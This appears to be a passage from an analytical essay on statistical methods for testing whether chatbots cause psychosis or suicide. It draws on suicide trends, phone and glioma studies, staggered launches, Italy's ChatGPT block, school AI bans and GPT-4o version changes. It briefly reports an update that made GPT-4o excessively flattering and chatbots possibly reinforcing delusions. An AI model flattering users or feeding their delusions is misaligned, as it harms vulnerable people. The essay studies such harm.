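National figures for psychosis are harder to interpret, because a first episode is counted only if the patient reaches a service that records it. In the hypothetical population of 100 million adults from the first section, chatbots added about 800 cases to an expected 26,600, an increase of 3%. Chance alone would rarely produce a change that large, since its standard deviation is only 0.6%, but the pre-ChatGPT trends in South Korea described earlier could produce one in one to three years.

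Flat suicide figures can't rule out that chatbots cause thousands of psychotic disorders a year. If chatbots caused 5,000 a year and 1% of those patients died by suicide within the year (both numbers are assumed), the American suicide total would rise by 50, or 0.1%.

### How large an excess could stay hidden

With about 49,000 suicides a year, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 220, or 0.45%. If nothing else changed, 500 extra deaths would be just over two standard deviations and would attract some attention. But other things change all the time, and the annual total fell by 5%, or roughly 2,400 deaths, between 2018 and 2020.

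Suicides fell by 492 in 2024, and the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes told the Associated Press that it was unclear whether this was a "blip", according to HealthDay's *Suicide deaths fell slightly in 2024, CDC reports* (2025). Another fall of 492 would have brought the 2025 total to 48,332, but the provisional count is 457 higher. Chatbots may have caused 457 deaths that offset a continuing decline, or the decline may have stopped, and the national total would be the same either way.

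More years of data would not help much. Averaging over five years would cut the chance variation from 0.45% to 0.2%, but researchers would still have to guess how the suicide rate would have changed over those years without AI.

### Looking at narrower groups

An excess is easier to see in a small group if most of the harm falls on that group. The next table assumes 500 excess deaths, all in one group at a time. The figure for ages 15 to 34 is the 2024 suicide rate multiplied by the population implied by Ahmad and colleagues' death rates. The figure for ages 10 to 17 is the average from before *13 Reasons Why* was released.

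| Group containing all 500 assumed deaths | Suicides a year | Standard deviation from chance | Increase from 500 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 49,000 | 220 (0.45%) | 1% |
| Ages 15–34 | 13,900 | 118 (0.8%) | 3.6% |
| Ages 10–17 | 1,400 | 37 (2.7%) | 36% |

A 36% increase in suicides among children would be obvious. But if chatbots raised suicides by 1% at every age, there would be only 14 extra deaths among children, which is well within chance variation, so the figures for children would be less useful than the national total for detecting the effect.

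Suicide has fallen among young Americans, who use chatbots most. In the latest comparison that Becker's Behavioral Health reports, the rate at ages 15 to 34 fell about 4%, from 15.9 to 15.2 per 100,000. This is better evidence against a large effect than the flat national total, but it still depends on what would have happened without chatbots. If the rate would otherwise have fallen by 8%, chatbots caused about 500 deaths in that group.

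Testing many groups makes false positives more likely. Suppose researchers divide the population into 20 groups by age and sex, test each at the usual 5% level, and chatbots have no effect on any of them. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will show a "significant" change. To bring that chance back to 5%, researchers need a threshold of about 0.25% for each group. For children aged 10 to 17, the stricter threshold raises the excess that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting from about 105 deaths to about 145, even with a perfectly known baseline. Researchers can keep the 5% threshold by choosing one group in advance, but they will miss the harm if it occurs in a different group.

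### When falls cancel rises

A national total reflects only net harm, so chatbots could cause many suicides without raising it if they prevented as many.

The national suicide total can also stay flat while chatbots cause a net excess of deaths, if other changes prevent about as many. The United States opened a national crisis line, 988, in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. KFF suggests that the crisis line, wider health benefits and growing distance from the pandemic may have contributed to the small decline in suicide. If these changes prevented 1,500 deaths a year while chatbots added 1,500, the total would stay flat, but removing the chatbots would save 1,500 lives a year.

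Totals for broad categories can also hide opposite trends within them. *Trends in Intracranial Glioma Incidence and Mortality in the United States, 1975-2018* found that the incidence of glioma, the most common kind of brain cancer, fell by 0.4% a year from 1987 to 2018. It also found that glioblastoma, the most common type of glioma, became more common.

### The same mistake with a rising rate

Neither a flat suicide rate nor a rising one can show whether chatbots cause suicides. Registered suicides in England and Wales rose 7.6%, from 5,642 in 2022 to 6,069 in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. That increase is about four times what chance would typically produce. But because inquests take so long, many of the people whose deaths were registered in 2023 had died before or shortly after ChatGPT's release. The US total fell slightly in the same year.

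Timing can mislead in other ways. CDC's *Differences in Suicide Rates, by Race and Ethnicity and Age Group* cites a 62% rise in suicide among Americans aged 10 to 24 between 2007 and 2021. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT in 2007, that rise would look like strong evidence of harm. Coroners in England and Wales have used a lower standard of proof for suicide since July 2018, when it changed from "beyond all reasonable doubt" to the balance of probabilities. Later years would look worse against a baseline from before that change.

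Some apparent rises come from comparing a crude rate with an age-adjusted one. WHDH's *Suicide deaths reached a record high in the US in 2022* (2023) put that year's American rate at 14.9 per 100,000, 5% above the previous record of 14.2 in 2018. The 14.9 appears to be a crude rate, which is deaths divided by population, while the 14.2 is adjusted for age. The two kinds of rate differ by about 5%. For 2024, the American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026) gives a crude rate of 14.4, compared with the adjusted rate of 13.7. The age-adjusted rate for 2022 was less than 1% above the rate for 2018.

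### Mobile phones and brain tumours

Researchers have spent more than a decade on a similar problem with mobile phones. Nearly everyone came to use one, and some studies linked them to glioma, but national glioma rates stayed almost flat. Most of the studies that found a link were case-control studies, which asked patients and healthy people about their past phone use. Patients looking for an explanation for their illness may overestimate how much they used their phones.

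*Mobile phone use and glioma risk* (Little, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2012) compared the risks reported by two earlier studies with 24,813 glioma cases among white American adults. Between 1992 and 2008, mobile phone use went from rare to nearly universal, while glioma incidence changed by −0.02% a year (interval −0.28% to 0.25%). If the risks reported by a Swedish case-control study had been correct, incidence in 2008 should have been more than 40% higher than it was. The flat trend was compatible with the smaller risks reported by Interphone, a 13-country study.

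The comparison needs an assumption about induction time, the delay between exposure and the appearance of the harm. The expected incidence is

baseline × (1 + p × (RR − 1))

where p is now the share of people who have been exposed for at least that long. Little and colleagues calculated that a rate ratio of 1.5 with a ten-year delay would have raised incidence by only 10.7% by 2008. That corresponds to p of about 21%, because few people had phones in 1998. With no delay and nearly universal use, the same ratio would have raised incidence by almost 50%.

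*Mobile phone use and incidence of glioma in the Nordic countries 1979-2008* (Deltour, Auvinen and colleagues, 2012) used 35,250 cases to test several combinations of risk and delay. The data excluded a rate ratio of 2.0 with a delay of up to 15 years, 1.5 with up to 10 years, and 1.2 with up to 5 years. Smaller or slower effects remained possible. Maria Feychting, a co-author, said the analysis gave no information about increases after 20 or 30 years (Karolinska Institutet, 2012).

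Eight more years of data ruled out more possibilities. In *Time trends in mobile phone use and glioma incidence among males* (2022), Deltour, Poulsen and colleagues calculated how many cases each assumed rate ratio and delay would have produced, then compared that with the actual number. For a ratio of 2.5 and a five-year delay, the actual number of cases among men aged 40 to 59 was only 60% of the expected number, so that combination was clearly wrong. The next table gives the smallest ratio they tested that was too high to fit the data.

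| Assumed delay | Men aged 40–59 | Men aged 60–69 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 15 years | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 20 years | 1.5 | 2.5 |

(The paper's abstract gives 1.08 for the first entry, but in its detailed results 1.08 still fitted the data.)

The limits are looser for older men largely because their incidence was already rising by 0.6% a year, compared with 0.1% for the younger group. With a ten-year delay, the only tested ratio that fitted the older men's data was 1.3; lower ones predicted too few cases. Taken literally, this would mean phones had raised older men's risk by 30%. But when the researchers attributed more of the background rise to other causes, such as better cancer registration, the best fit dropped to between 1.1 and 1.2. Much of the apparent effect therefore came from assumptions about the background trend.

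Better detection can also raise the number of recorded cases. Zhang and Muscat (2025), in *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use*, found that benign brain tumours in the United States increased by 1.9% a year from 2004 to 2021, or about 38% in total. They attribute this to more brain scans, which find tumours that cause no symptoms. Acoustic neuromas, which grow on a nerve close to where people hold their phones, did not increase. If phones were responsible for the rise, these tumours should have been among the first to increase.

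Researchers disagree about how much weight such trends deserve. *Childhood brain tumours and use of mobile phones* (Aydin, Feychting and colleagues, 2012) calls it essential to check case-control results against trends, because case-control studies have well-known weaknesses. *Increasing Rates of Brain Tumours in the Swedish National Inpatient Register* argues that national data without information on individual phone use are worth less than case-control studies. Both points are reasonable, but they apply to different sizes of effect. A flat national trend is good evidence against a rate ratio of 2 that should already have appeared, but poor evidence about a ratio of 1.05.

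*The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk*, a review by Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues commissioned by the World Health Organization, used trends in roughly this way. The reviewers combined studies of individuals and found a rate ratio for glioma of 1.01 (interval 0.89 to 1.13). They concluded with moderate certainty that mobile phones probably do not increase the risk. Three trend studies had shown that ratios above 1.5 after ten or more years were implausible, so the reviewers also recalculated the ratio for long-term users without five studies that reported implausibly large effects. This gave 0.95 (interval 0.86 to 1.05), and the remaining studies agreed closely. The second result depends partly on the trend data, because the reviewers used trends to decide which studies to exclude, but the main estimate of 1.01 did not depend on that exclusion.

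The dispute continues. Kundi and Hutter (2026), in *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies on the Relationship Between Mobile Phone Use*, propose that phones make existing tumours grow faster, so that doctors diagnose them earlier. In their model, the rate ratio is roughly e^(βs), where s is how many years earlier the diagnosis comes and β is the rate at which incidence rises with age, about 0.03 to 0.05 a year for glioma. They estimate that s is 32% of the time someone has used a phone. One year of use would therefore raise incidence by less than 2%, which no trend study could detect.

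After 15 years of phone use, though, diagnosis would come 4.8 years earlier and incidence would rise by 15% to 27%. That rise should be visible in a population where most men have used phones for that long, unless something else was lowering their risk. The nearly flat Nordic trend therefore counts against the proposal but does not refute it. Kundi and Hutter's estimate also rests on four case-control results and leaves out the large cohort studies, which followed people over time and found little or no increase.

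### Turning a flat rate into an upper bound

The phone studies were useful because they calculated how large an effect could be, given a stated delay, before it would contradict the data, rather than only reporting that nothing had happened. The same can be done for chatbots and suicide, but the result depends heavily on how much suicide rates would have fallen without chatbots.

Everything in the next table except the recorded death counts is assumed. The table applies different assumed falls to the 49,476 American suicides in 2022 and compares the results with the 48,789 in 2025. One column assumes that chatbots affect suicide risk immediately and that half the population uses them. The other assumes a two-year delay and that only a fifth of the population had used chatbots for that long. Both assume that users would have had an average risk without chatbots.

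| Assumed fall without chatbots, 2022–2025 | Expected deaths in 2025 | Excess | Rate ratio, no delay | Rate ratio, two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49,476 | −687 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 5% | 47,002 | 1,787 | 1.08 | 1.19 |
| 10% | 44,528 | 4,261 | 1.19 | 1.48 |

If suicides would not have fallen by more than 5% without chatbots, the net excess in 2025 was at most about 2,150 deaths, including a margin for chance. If chatbots had immediately doubled the suicide risk of half the population, there would have been more than 20,000 extra deaths, too many for any plausible fall from other causes to offset. But the limit is consistent with hundreds of excess deaths, none, or a net benefit. It also doesn't cover harm that takes five years to appear, because hardly anyone had used a modern chatbot for that long.

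Suicide rates give a looser limit than glioma rates mainly because their baseline is less stable. The glioma rate among middle-aged Nordic men changed by 0.1% a year for 37 years, while the American suicide rate can change by several per cent in two years. A better estimate of the baseline would therefore help more than data on more deaths. If researchers could show that suicides would have fallen by between 4% and 6% without chatbots, instead of between 0% and 10%, the width of the range of possible excess deaths would shrink from about 5,000 to about 1,000. Data from places where people got chatbots later could provide such an estimate.

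## Comparing places that got AI at different times

The usual way to compare places that got a product at different times is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in an exposed group over the same period.

In the hypothetical example below, region A gets a chatbot in January 2024 and region B doesn't get it until 2026. The numbers are new cases of psychosis per 100,000 person-years.

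| Assumed example | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A (chatbot from 2024) | 30 | 36 | +6 |
| Region B (no chatbot yet) | 24 | 28 | +4 |

The estimated excess is 6 − 4 = 2 cases per 100,000. Someone who looked only at region A would attribute all six extra cases to the chatbot, although incidence was also rising where nobody had it. Comparing the two regions only in 2025 would give an excess of eight, but most of that gap existed before the launch.

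### What the method assumes

The most important assumption is parallel trends, meaning that without the chatbot, incidence in A would have risen by the same amount as in B. Nobody can test this directly. Researchers can check whether incidence followed similar trends in both regions in earlier years, but a new clinic that opened in A in 2024 would break the assumption even if the trends had matched for a decade.

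Trends that are parallel in absolute numbers usually aren't parallel in percentages, as Eckles notes in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023). Incidence in B rose by 4 per 100,000, or one sixth. If we assume that incidence in A would also have risen by one sixth without the chatbot, it would have reached 35, and the excess is 1 instead of 2. The two calculations agree when both regions start at the same level, so a comparison region with a similar baseline is much more useful.

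The method also assumes no anticipation, meaning that the launch had no effect in A before it happened. If thousands of people in A had tested the chatbot in 2023, some of its harm would already be in the baseline, and the estimate would be too low.

Finally, the launch in A must not affect B. This assumption fails if people in B reach the chatbot through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. Any harm the chatbot causes in B raises the comparison figure, which makes the estimate of harm in A too low.

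### Facebook's opening to American colleges

Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to other colleges in stages before admitting the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used this staggered opening to estimate Facebook's effect on students' mental health.

The researchers had the dates when Facebook opened to 775 colleges. Earlier studies had published the first 100, and they worked out the rest from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed the colleges that had access. Their health data came from the National College Health Assessment, a twice-yearly survey, with more than 430,000 responses from spring 2000 to spring 2008. To protect colleges' privacy, the survey's owner removed their names and gave the researchers only the semester in which each got Facebook. This put the colleges into four groups,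 which got access between spring 2004 and autumn 2005.

The team combined all the survey's questions about recent mental health into one index, covering symptoms such as hopelessness and anxiety as well as diagnoses and treatment. They compared the change in this index at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges whose access had not changed.

Facebook's arrival worsened the mental health index by 0.085 standard deviations (standard error 0.033, 95% interval about 0.02 to 0.15). This is equivalent to an estimated rise of about 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from 25%. The effect was largest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics predicted a high risk of mental illness.

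Several features of the rollout made it unusually informative:

- Students needed an email address from a college that had access, so the starting date was sharp and hard to evade.
- About 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile by September 2005, and nearly three quarters of users logged in every day by early 2006.
- Students had few similar sites to use while they waited.
- The survey had asked the same questions for years before Facebook existed.

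The comparison also includes effects on students who never joined. If a student's friends spent their evenings on Facebook and stopped visiting, any resulting loneliness would count. A study that compared users with non-users at the same college would miss this harm, or even treat it as part of the baseline. But the average effect is too large to come mainly from non-users. They were about 15% of students, so to account for the whole effect, they would have had to worsen by about 0.57 standard deviations on average.

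### Checks and objections

Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that the groups of colleges were diverging before Facebook arrived. When they allowed each group its own linear trend, the estimate fell only slightly, to 0.077.

Another possibility is that Facebook made students more willing to admit to problems. If so, they should have skipped fewer of the mental health questions after it arrived, but the share of missing answers did not change. Students also did not report more of other stigmatised experiences, such as sexual assault or illegal drug use.

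Eckles finds the design promising but is not convinced by the result. Facebook opened first at elite universities and reached many community colleges last. The first group already had worse mental health than the last, by about as much as the estimated effect. Much of the useful comparison is also between these two groups, because one had Facebook for two semesters while the other did not. Without the first group, the estimate drops to 0.059 with a standard error of 0.040, which is compatible with no effect.

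The researchers replied that dropping the first group could make the estimate too low, because its students had used Facebook longest and some were more vulnerable. Eckles answered that if those students already had a higher risk of mental illness, there is more reason to doubt that their mental health would have followed the same trend as other students'.

Braghieri and colleagues also compared students within the same college and survey wave, which avoids this problem. They found worse mental health among students who had been exposed to Facebook for longer. In early 2006, for example, a Harvard senior had been exposed for more than three semesters and a first-year student for one. This comparison could still mislead if older students' mental health was worsening relative to younger students' for other reasons. But that would be a different error from the one Eckles describes, so the two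 results together are stronger evidence than either alone.

The same survey could detect a small effect on depression because depression is common, but it would have been too small to detect one on psychosis. The main analysis covers about 360,000 responses. At the European rate for ages 18 to 24 given earlier, 44.2 per 100,000 a year, that many students would have about 159 new psychotic disorders in a year. A 5% increase would add about eight, which is less than the standard deviation of about 13 expected from chance alone.

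### Why staggered launches can fool a simple regression

When places get a product at different times, researchers have often fitted an equation like this one:

incidence = place effect + year effect + β × exposed

"Exposed" is 1 once a place has the product and 0 before, and β is meant to be the product's average effect. The place effects remove permanent differences between places, and the year effects remove changes common to all places.

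Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, proved that β is a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups over two periods. Some of these comparisons use places that already have the product as controls for places that just got it. This works if the product's effect stays constant, but if the effect grows, the regression subtracts the increase in harm in the earlier places from the new harm in the later ones.

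The next example assumes three places of equal size, each with a baseline of 20 cases per 100,000 that would have stayed constant without the product. The product adds 2 cases in its first year and 6 in its second.

| Assumed example | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place A (launch at start of year 2) | 20 | 22 | 26 |
| Place B (launch at start of year 3) | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| Place C (no launch) | 20 | 20 | 20 |

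The true effects are 2 and 6 in A and 2 in B, an average of 3.3. The regression averages four comparisons and gives 2.0.

| Comparison | Estimate | Weight in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| A against C | 4 | 1/3 |
| B against C | 2 | 1/3 |
| A against B, before B's launch | 2 | 1/6 |
| B against A, after A's launch | −2 | 1/6 |

The faulty comparison is in the last row. Between years 2 and 3, incidence rose by 2 in B and by 4 in A, so B's launch appears to have prevented two cases.

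Without place C, the regression averages only the last two rows, with equal weight, so its estimate is even further off, at exactly zero. A product that increased illness everywhere it was introduced, and by more each year, would appear harmless. Harm from chatbots could easily grow this way if it builds up over months of use or if people gradually use them more.

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid the faulty comparisons by estimating a separate effect for each group of places and each period. In its simplest form, their estimate for places that launched at time g, measured at a later time t, is

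effect(g, t) = change from just before g to t in those places − the same change in places without the product

For A in year 3 this is (26 − 20) − (20 − 20) = 6. It is 2 for both A in year 2 and B in year 3, so all three estimates are right. Researchers can then average them to suit their question, for example by time since launch. If the places differ in age or income, the method gives more weight to comparison places that resemble the exposed ones.

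When every place eventually gets the product, places that don't have it yet can serve as the comparison. However, the method then can't estimate the effect in any period after the last launch. With only A and B, it would correctly estimate the effect of 2 in A's first year but give no estimate for year 3, when the harm is greatest.

The same limit applied to Facebook. Braghieri and colleagues could use the newer methods to estimate effects only for the launch semester and the two after it. The estimated effect grew over time with those methods but stayed fairly flat with the ordinary regression, probably because of the regression's faulty comparisons.

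A better method of estimating the effect doesn't make the trends parallel. Callaway and Sant'Anna applied their method to minimum wage increases in American states and found that the increases tended to reduce teenage employment. But they also found evidence, using their own test, that the states had not been on parallel trends, and they advised readers to interpret the result with care.

### Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT

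Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late April. It announced the block only a day in advance, so people had almost no time to prepare. Neighbouring countries kept access. Economists used the block to study programmers, whose work on the code-hosting site GitHub leaves a public record of every change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 1,800 GitHub users in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished version of a program on a given day fell by about half over the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered.

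That result is fragile. Only about 2.4% of these users make a release on a given day, so the fall amounts to roughly 23 releases among fewer than a thousand Italians. It was also the only statistically significant effect among the 16 in the paper's main table, which cover different measures, groups and days, and chance alone would produce about one.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced their paper from the previous year with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. It covered more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at the four working days before Italy blocked ChatGPT and the four after. Overall output didn't change significantly, though Italian users resolved slightly fewer issues (reported problems). Output rose among people with newer GitHub accounts. The share of them active on a given day went up by about 2 percentage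 points, from 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The economists suggest that ChatGPT had been giving inexperienced programmers faulty code or distracting them.

A third analysis, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the block. Estimates of the block's effect therefore include a large fall, no overall change and a moderate fall, mostly because researchers studied different people and measured output differently. A sharp starting date doesn't determine whom to study or what to measure, so anyone planning a similar study of health should choose the outcome in advance.

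Many Italians also bypassed the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day and by an average of 21 points over the week. Use of the harder-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 10%.

Evading a ban usually makes its effect look smaller. If 30% of ChatGPT's Italian users kept their access, a comparison between countries would capture only 70% of the effect of losing it. But evasion can also create a false effect on productivity, because programmers lose coding time while they set up VPNs. In 2023 Kreitmeir and Raschky thought this lost time probably explained the fall in releases.

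### Why the block reveals little about illness

Programmers produce measurable output nearly every day, so the 2024 paper had about 290,000 daily observations from eight days. A study of a rare illness would have far fewer cases to compare.

Assume that Italy has 50 million adults, that 10% of them used ChatGPT in March 2023, and that new psychotic disorders occur at the usual rate of 26.6 per 100,000 person-years. Without any effect from ChatGPT, about 1,020 people would develop a psychotic disorder in four weeks, with a 95% range of about plus or minus 63. If the rate ratio for users were 1.05, ChatGPT would add five cases. Even if the block had prevented all five, the drop would have been too small to distinguish from chance variation.

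A rate ratio of 2 would add about 100 cases, enough to notice if they stopped as soon as the block began, but that is unlikely. An episode that reaches a clinic in April may have started with conversations in February, and many patients take months to see a doctor. Existing harm would therefore continue through most of the block and not fade until it had ended.

Harm from a product can continue after the product is taken away. A person who has come to believe that a chatbot is divine may go on believing it without the chatbot. A study of a place that blocks a product therefore measures only the harm that stops during the study period, which can be much less than the harm the product caused.

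### Launches that reached Europe late

ChatGPT's release allows few useful comparisons because OpenAI opened it to most of the world at once. It was unavailable in China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries, but those countries differ from the rest of the world in too many ways to make good controls. Other AI products reached the European Union months after the United States.

| Product | Wide release in the United States | Release in the European Union | Gap |
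|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard, now Gemini | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's chatbot Claude | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI, the assistant in WhatsApp and Instagram | April 2024 | March 2025 | 11 months |
| Google's AI Overviews, summaries above search results | May 2024 | March 2025 (first countries) | 10 months |

Bard and Claude are the weakest candidates. Both opened on clear dates, but people had to seek them out, and most of those who wanted a chatbot already had ChatGPT. Few people's total exposure to chatbots can have changed much in the week Claude arrived.

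Meta AI is more promising because Meta put it inside apps that hundreds of millions of Europeans already used. Some people who would never have opened an account with a chatbot company could now start a conversation from WhatsApp. Researchers would still need figures for actual use in each country before and after the launch, because people with access to the chatbot may not have long conversations with it.

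AI Overviews probably had the sharpest effect on exposure, since people see them without choosing to. They would suit a study of whether search summaries change how people respond to physical symptoms, such as how often they visit an emergency department. They are a poor test for AI psychosis, because reading a few sentences above a list of links is very different from having a three-hour conversation.

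All four launches give researchers too few separate regions to compare. Facebook reached 775 colleges in four groups, but Claude and Meta AI each reached nearly the whole EU in one step. When 27 countries get a product in the same month, they protect against coincidence little more than one large country would. If energy prices or a new law affected European mental health that month, researchers would see that effect combined with the product's. AI Overviews are slightly better, because Google launched them in the United Kingdom in August 2024 and in Germany, Italy, Spain and several other countries in March 2025.

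Outcome data also vary between countries. The Nordic countries have health registers that cover everyone, and most European countries publish suicide counts by month or year. But countries count psychosis cases so differently that each has to serve as its own baseline, using the same method before and after the launch.

### How much substitution costs

The biggest problem is that ChatGPT was available throughout these delays. The table below assumes a rate ratio of 1.05 for chatbot use and the usual incidence of 26.6 per 100,000. It shows how much data would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect by comparing two regions before and after a launch in one of them.

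| Assumed rise in chatbot use caused by the launch | Rise in incidence | Cases needed in each of the four cells | Person-years in each cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0% to 50% | 2.5% | 51,000 | 190 million |
| From 40% to 60% | 1.0% | 330,000 | 1.2 billion |
| From 40% to 45% | 0.25% | 5.2 million | 20 billion |

The first row would require a region about the size of a large part of Europe to go from no chatbots to half the population using them. The last row would require more than twice the world's population for a year. These figures allow only for chance, and differences in trend between the regions would increase them.

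Larger effects are much easier to find. If chatbots doubled the risk of psychosis, a launch that raised use from 40% to 45% would raise incidence by 3.6%, and about 25,000 cases in each cell would be enough to detect it. That many cases would occur in 96 million person-years, which a group of large European countries could supply in a year. So the late launches might rule out a doubling of risk that appears quickly, but they can't distinguish a 5% increase from none.

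A country where chatbots arrived late and people then took them up quickly would be far more useful to study than a rich country that already had several and got another. Microsoft's figures show that use still differs greatly between countries, but places with low use often have poor records of mental illness. Researchers could also compare places within a country, as they have with earlier technologies. Braghieri and colleagues cite a study that linked the arrival of high-speed internet in Italy to more mental disorders among young adults, and others that linked the spread of Twitter and the Russian network VK to hate crimes.

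None of these launches can be used to measure the effect of a model change that reaches every region at once; that requires a comparison over time. A company could make regional comparisons much more reliable by choosing at random which regions get a product first, because early and late regions would then, on average, have followed parallel trends without the product.

### School restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

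In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City's one-year pause covers all students through eighth grade, about 600,000 children or two thirds of the total (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). The pause exempts assistive technology, and high schools may allow limited use. The Los Angeles restriction covers every grade. The district's software now blocks generative AI on students' district laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*), and the restriction applies for the 2026–27 school year while officials write new guidelines (Sunil, 2026, *Los Angeles school district restricts generative AI access for all students*).

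The NYC and LAUSD AI moratoriums could help researchers study learning, but they do not create a group of children without AI. *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* (Ross, 2026) points out that students can still use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on their own devices at home.

Students' use of AI at home shrinks the difference that a school restriction makes to average scores. Suppose 60% of students would use AI for schoolwork without the restriction, 50% still do with it, and using AI lowers a student's test score by 0.10 standard deviations. The restriction would then raise the district's average score by only 0.01 standard deviations. With 600,000 students, chance variation between individuals would be too small to hide that difference, but a new reading programme or a change in attendance could easily move a district's average by more.

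Finding no improvement in test scores therefore wouldn't show that AI has no effect on learning. Researchers should divide the change in scores by the change in use. In this example, dividing 0.01 by 0.10 (the 10-percentage-point fall in use) gives the true effect of 0.10 per user. This assumes that the restriction affects scores only by changing whether students use AI.

The assumption looks doubtful in New York because the city introduced strict screen limits at the same time. Taitt reports in *No AI until high school* that children up to second grade generally get no personal devices in class, grades 3 to 5 get 30 minutes a day, and middle school students get 45. If New York's scores rise, researchers won't know whether less AI or less time on laptops caused the improvement. Teachers may also still use AI to plan lessons, which would expose children to some of its output.

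Comparing students under the pause with the same grades in other large districts would probably work better than comparing eighth graders, who are under the pause, with ninth graders, who aren't. Eighth and ninth graders live in the same city, but the screen limits also stop at the end of middle school, high schools allow only restricted AI use, and New York's annual state tests end at eighth grade.

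Los Angeles may be a cleaner case than New York. The announcement surprised parents and even the school board, so students and teachers had little time to change their behaviour in advance. In New York, officials had told principals in July to pause software purchases. Los Angeles also restricts AI in high school, where students are more likely to use it. However, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) describes the policy as another move to limit classroom technology, so researchers would have to check what else changed there.

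Because each city is only one district, researchers could judge whether a change in Los Angeles is unusual by calculating the same difference for 50 large districts that did not restrict AI. If Los Angeles changed more than all 50, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 1 in 51. If ten of the others changed more, the result would be very weak evidence that the restriction had an effect. The comparison districts also have to keep their own policies unchanged for the year, which isn't certain when restrictions are spreading.

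Both cities had blocked ChatGPT in schools earlier, Los Angeles in December 2022 and New York in January 2023, and districts including Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland followed (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace ChatGPT. The dates were staggered, like Facebook's opening, but few children habitually used chatbots then and schools were still recovering from the pandemic, so a study of test scores from that spring would provide little evidence about 2026.

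### What the districts should measure

The most important measurement is how much the restriction changes AI use at school and at home. Without it, researchers who find no change in outcomes can't tell whether the technology is harmless or students ignored the restriction. Districts should survey students anonymously about their AI use, and ask the same questions in places with no restriction. Students who fear punishment may hide their use in Los Angeles but not elsewhere, which would make the policy look more effective than it is.

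Supervised tests measure learning better than homework does. A student who loses AI at school but uses it at home might keep the same homework marks while learning more or less than before. Researchers should also record which tools students use. If a district blocks a supervised tutor and students switch to a companion chatbot on their phones, the restriction could expose them more to the product that is more likely to harm them.

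The restrictions will not show whether chatbots affect suicide. At the earlier American rate of 4.2 deaths per 100,000 a year for ages 10 to 17, a group of 600,000 would have about 25 deaths a year, with a standard deviation of five. Most of the children in New York's pause are young enough to have a lower rate. The most worrying conversations also tend to be private, so blocking chatbots on school laptops may not affect them. Sleep problems, loneliness and use of chatbots for emotional support are common enough to measure, and one survey could cover them all along with AI use.

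## Comparing periods before and after a model changes

When a company replaces the model behind its chatbot, most of its users switch within days, while their ages, families, jobs and medical histories stay the same. Comparing the same population shortly before and after the change avoids the main problem with comparing users and non-users, who differ in many ways besides AI. It also works when everyone uses the product. However, it measures only how much more harmful one version is than another, not how either compares with no AI.

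Suppose again that 60 million of a population of 100 million adults use a chatbot, and that 26.6 per 100,000 of them develop a psychotic disorder each year. That is about 7,980 new cases among users in six months. If random variation were the only source of error, comparing the six months before a change with the six months after would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.4%. If they had only national totals and didn't know which patients were users, they could detect a difference equal to about 5.7% of the users' cases with the same probability.

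Real studies will be less precise, because this calculation makes several demanding assumptions:

- The model's behaviour changes sharply. If a company adjusts its model a little every week, there is no clear "before" to compare with.
- The induction time is short. If a delusion takes eight months of conversations to form, people who fall ill soon after the switch may have been harmed by the old model.
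- Researchers know which version each user had.
- Doctors keep recording cases in the same way.

The season and the existing trend matter too, as in any interrupted time series.

### The versions of GPT-4o

GPT-4o is the model that reporters and doctors have most often linked to AI psychosis. OpenAI's changes to it offer several possible comparisons.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Main difficulty for a before-and-after study |
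|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Released GPT-4o | The number of users was growing fast |
| Late April 2025 | Released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days | Very few days of exposure |
| 7 August 2025 | Made GPT-5 the default in place of GPT-4o, then gave GPT-4o back to paying users | Many users were upset, and some switched back |
| October 2025 | Updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress | Publicity about AI psychosis was growing |
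| February 2026 | Ended access to GPT-4o through its API, which other companies' software uses | The remaining users had chosen to stay |

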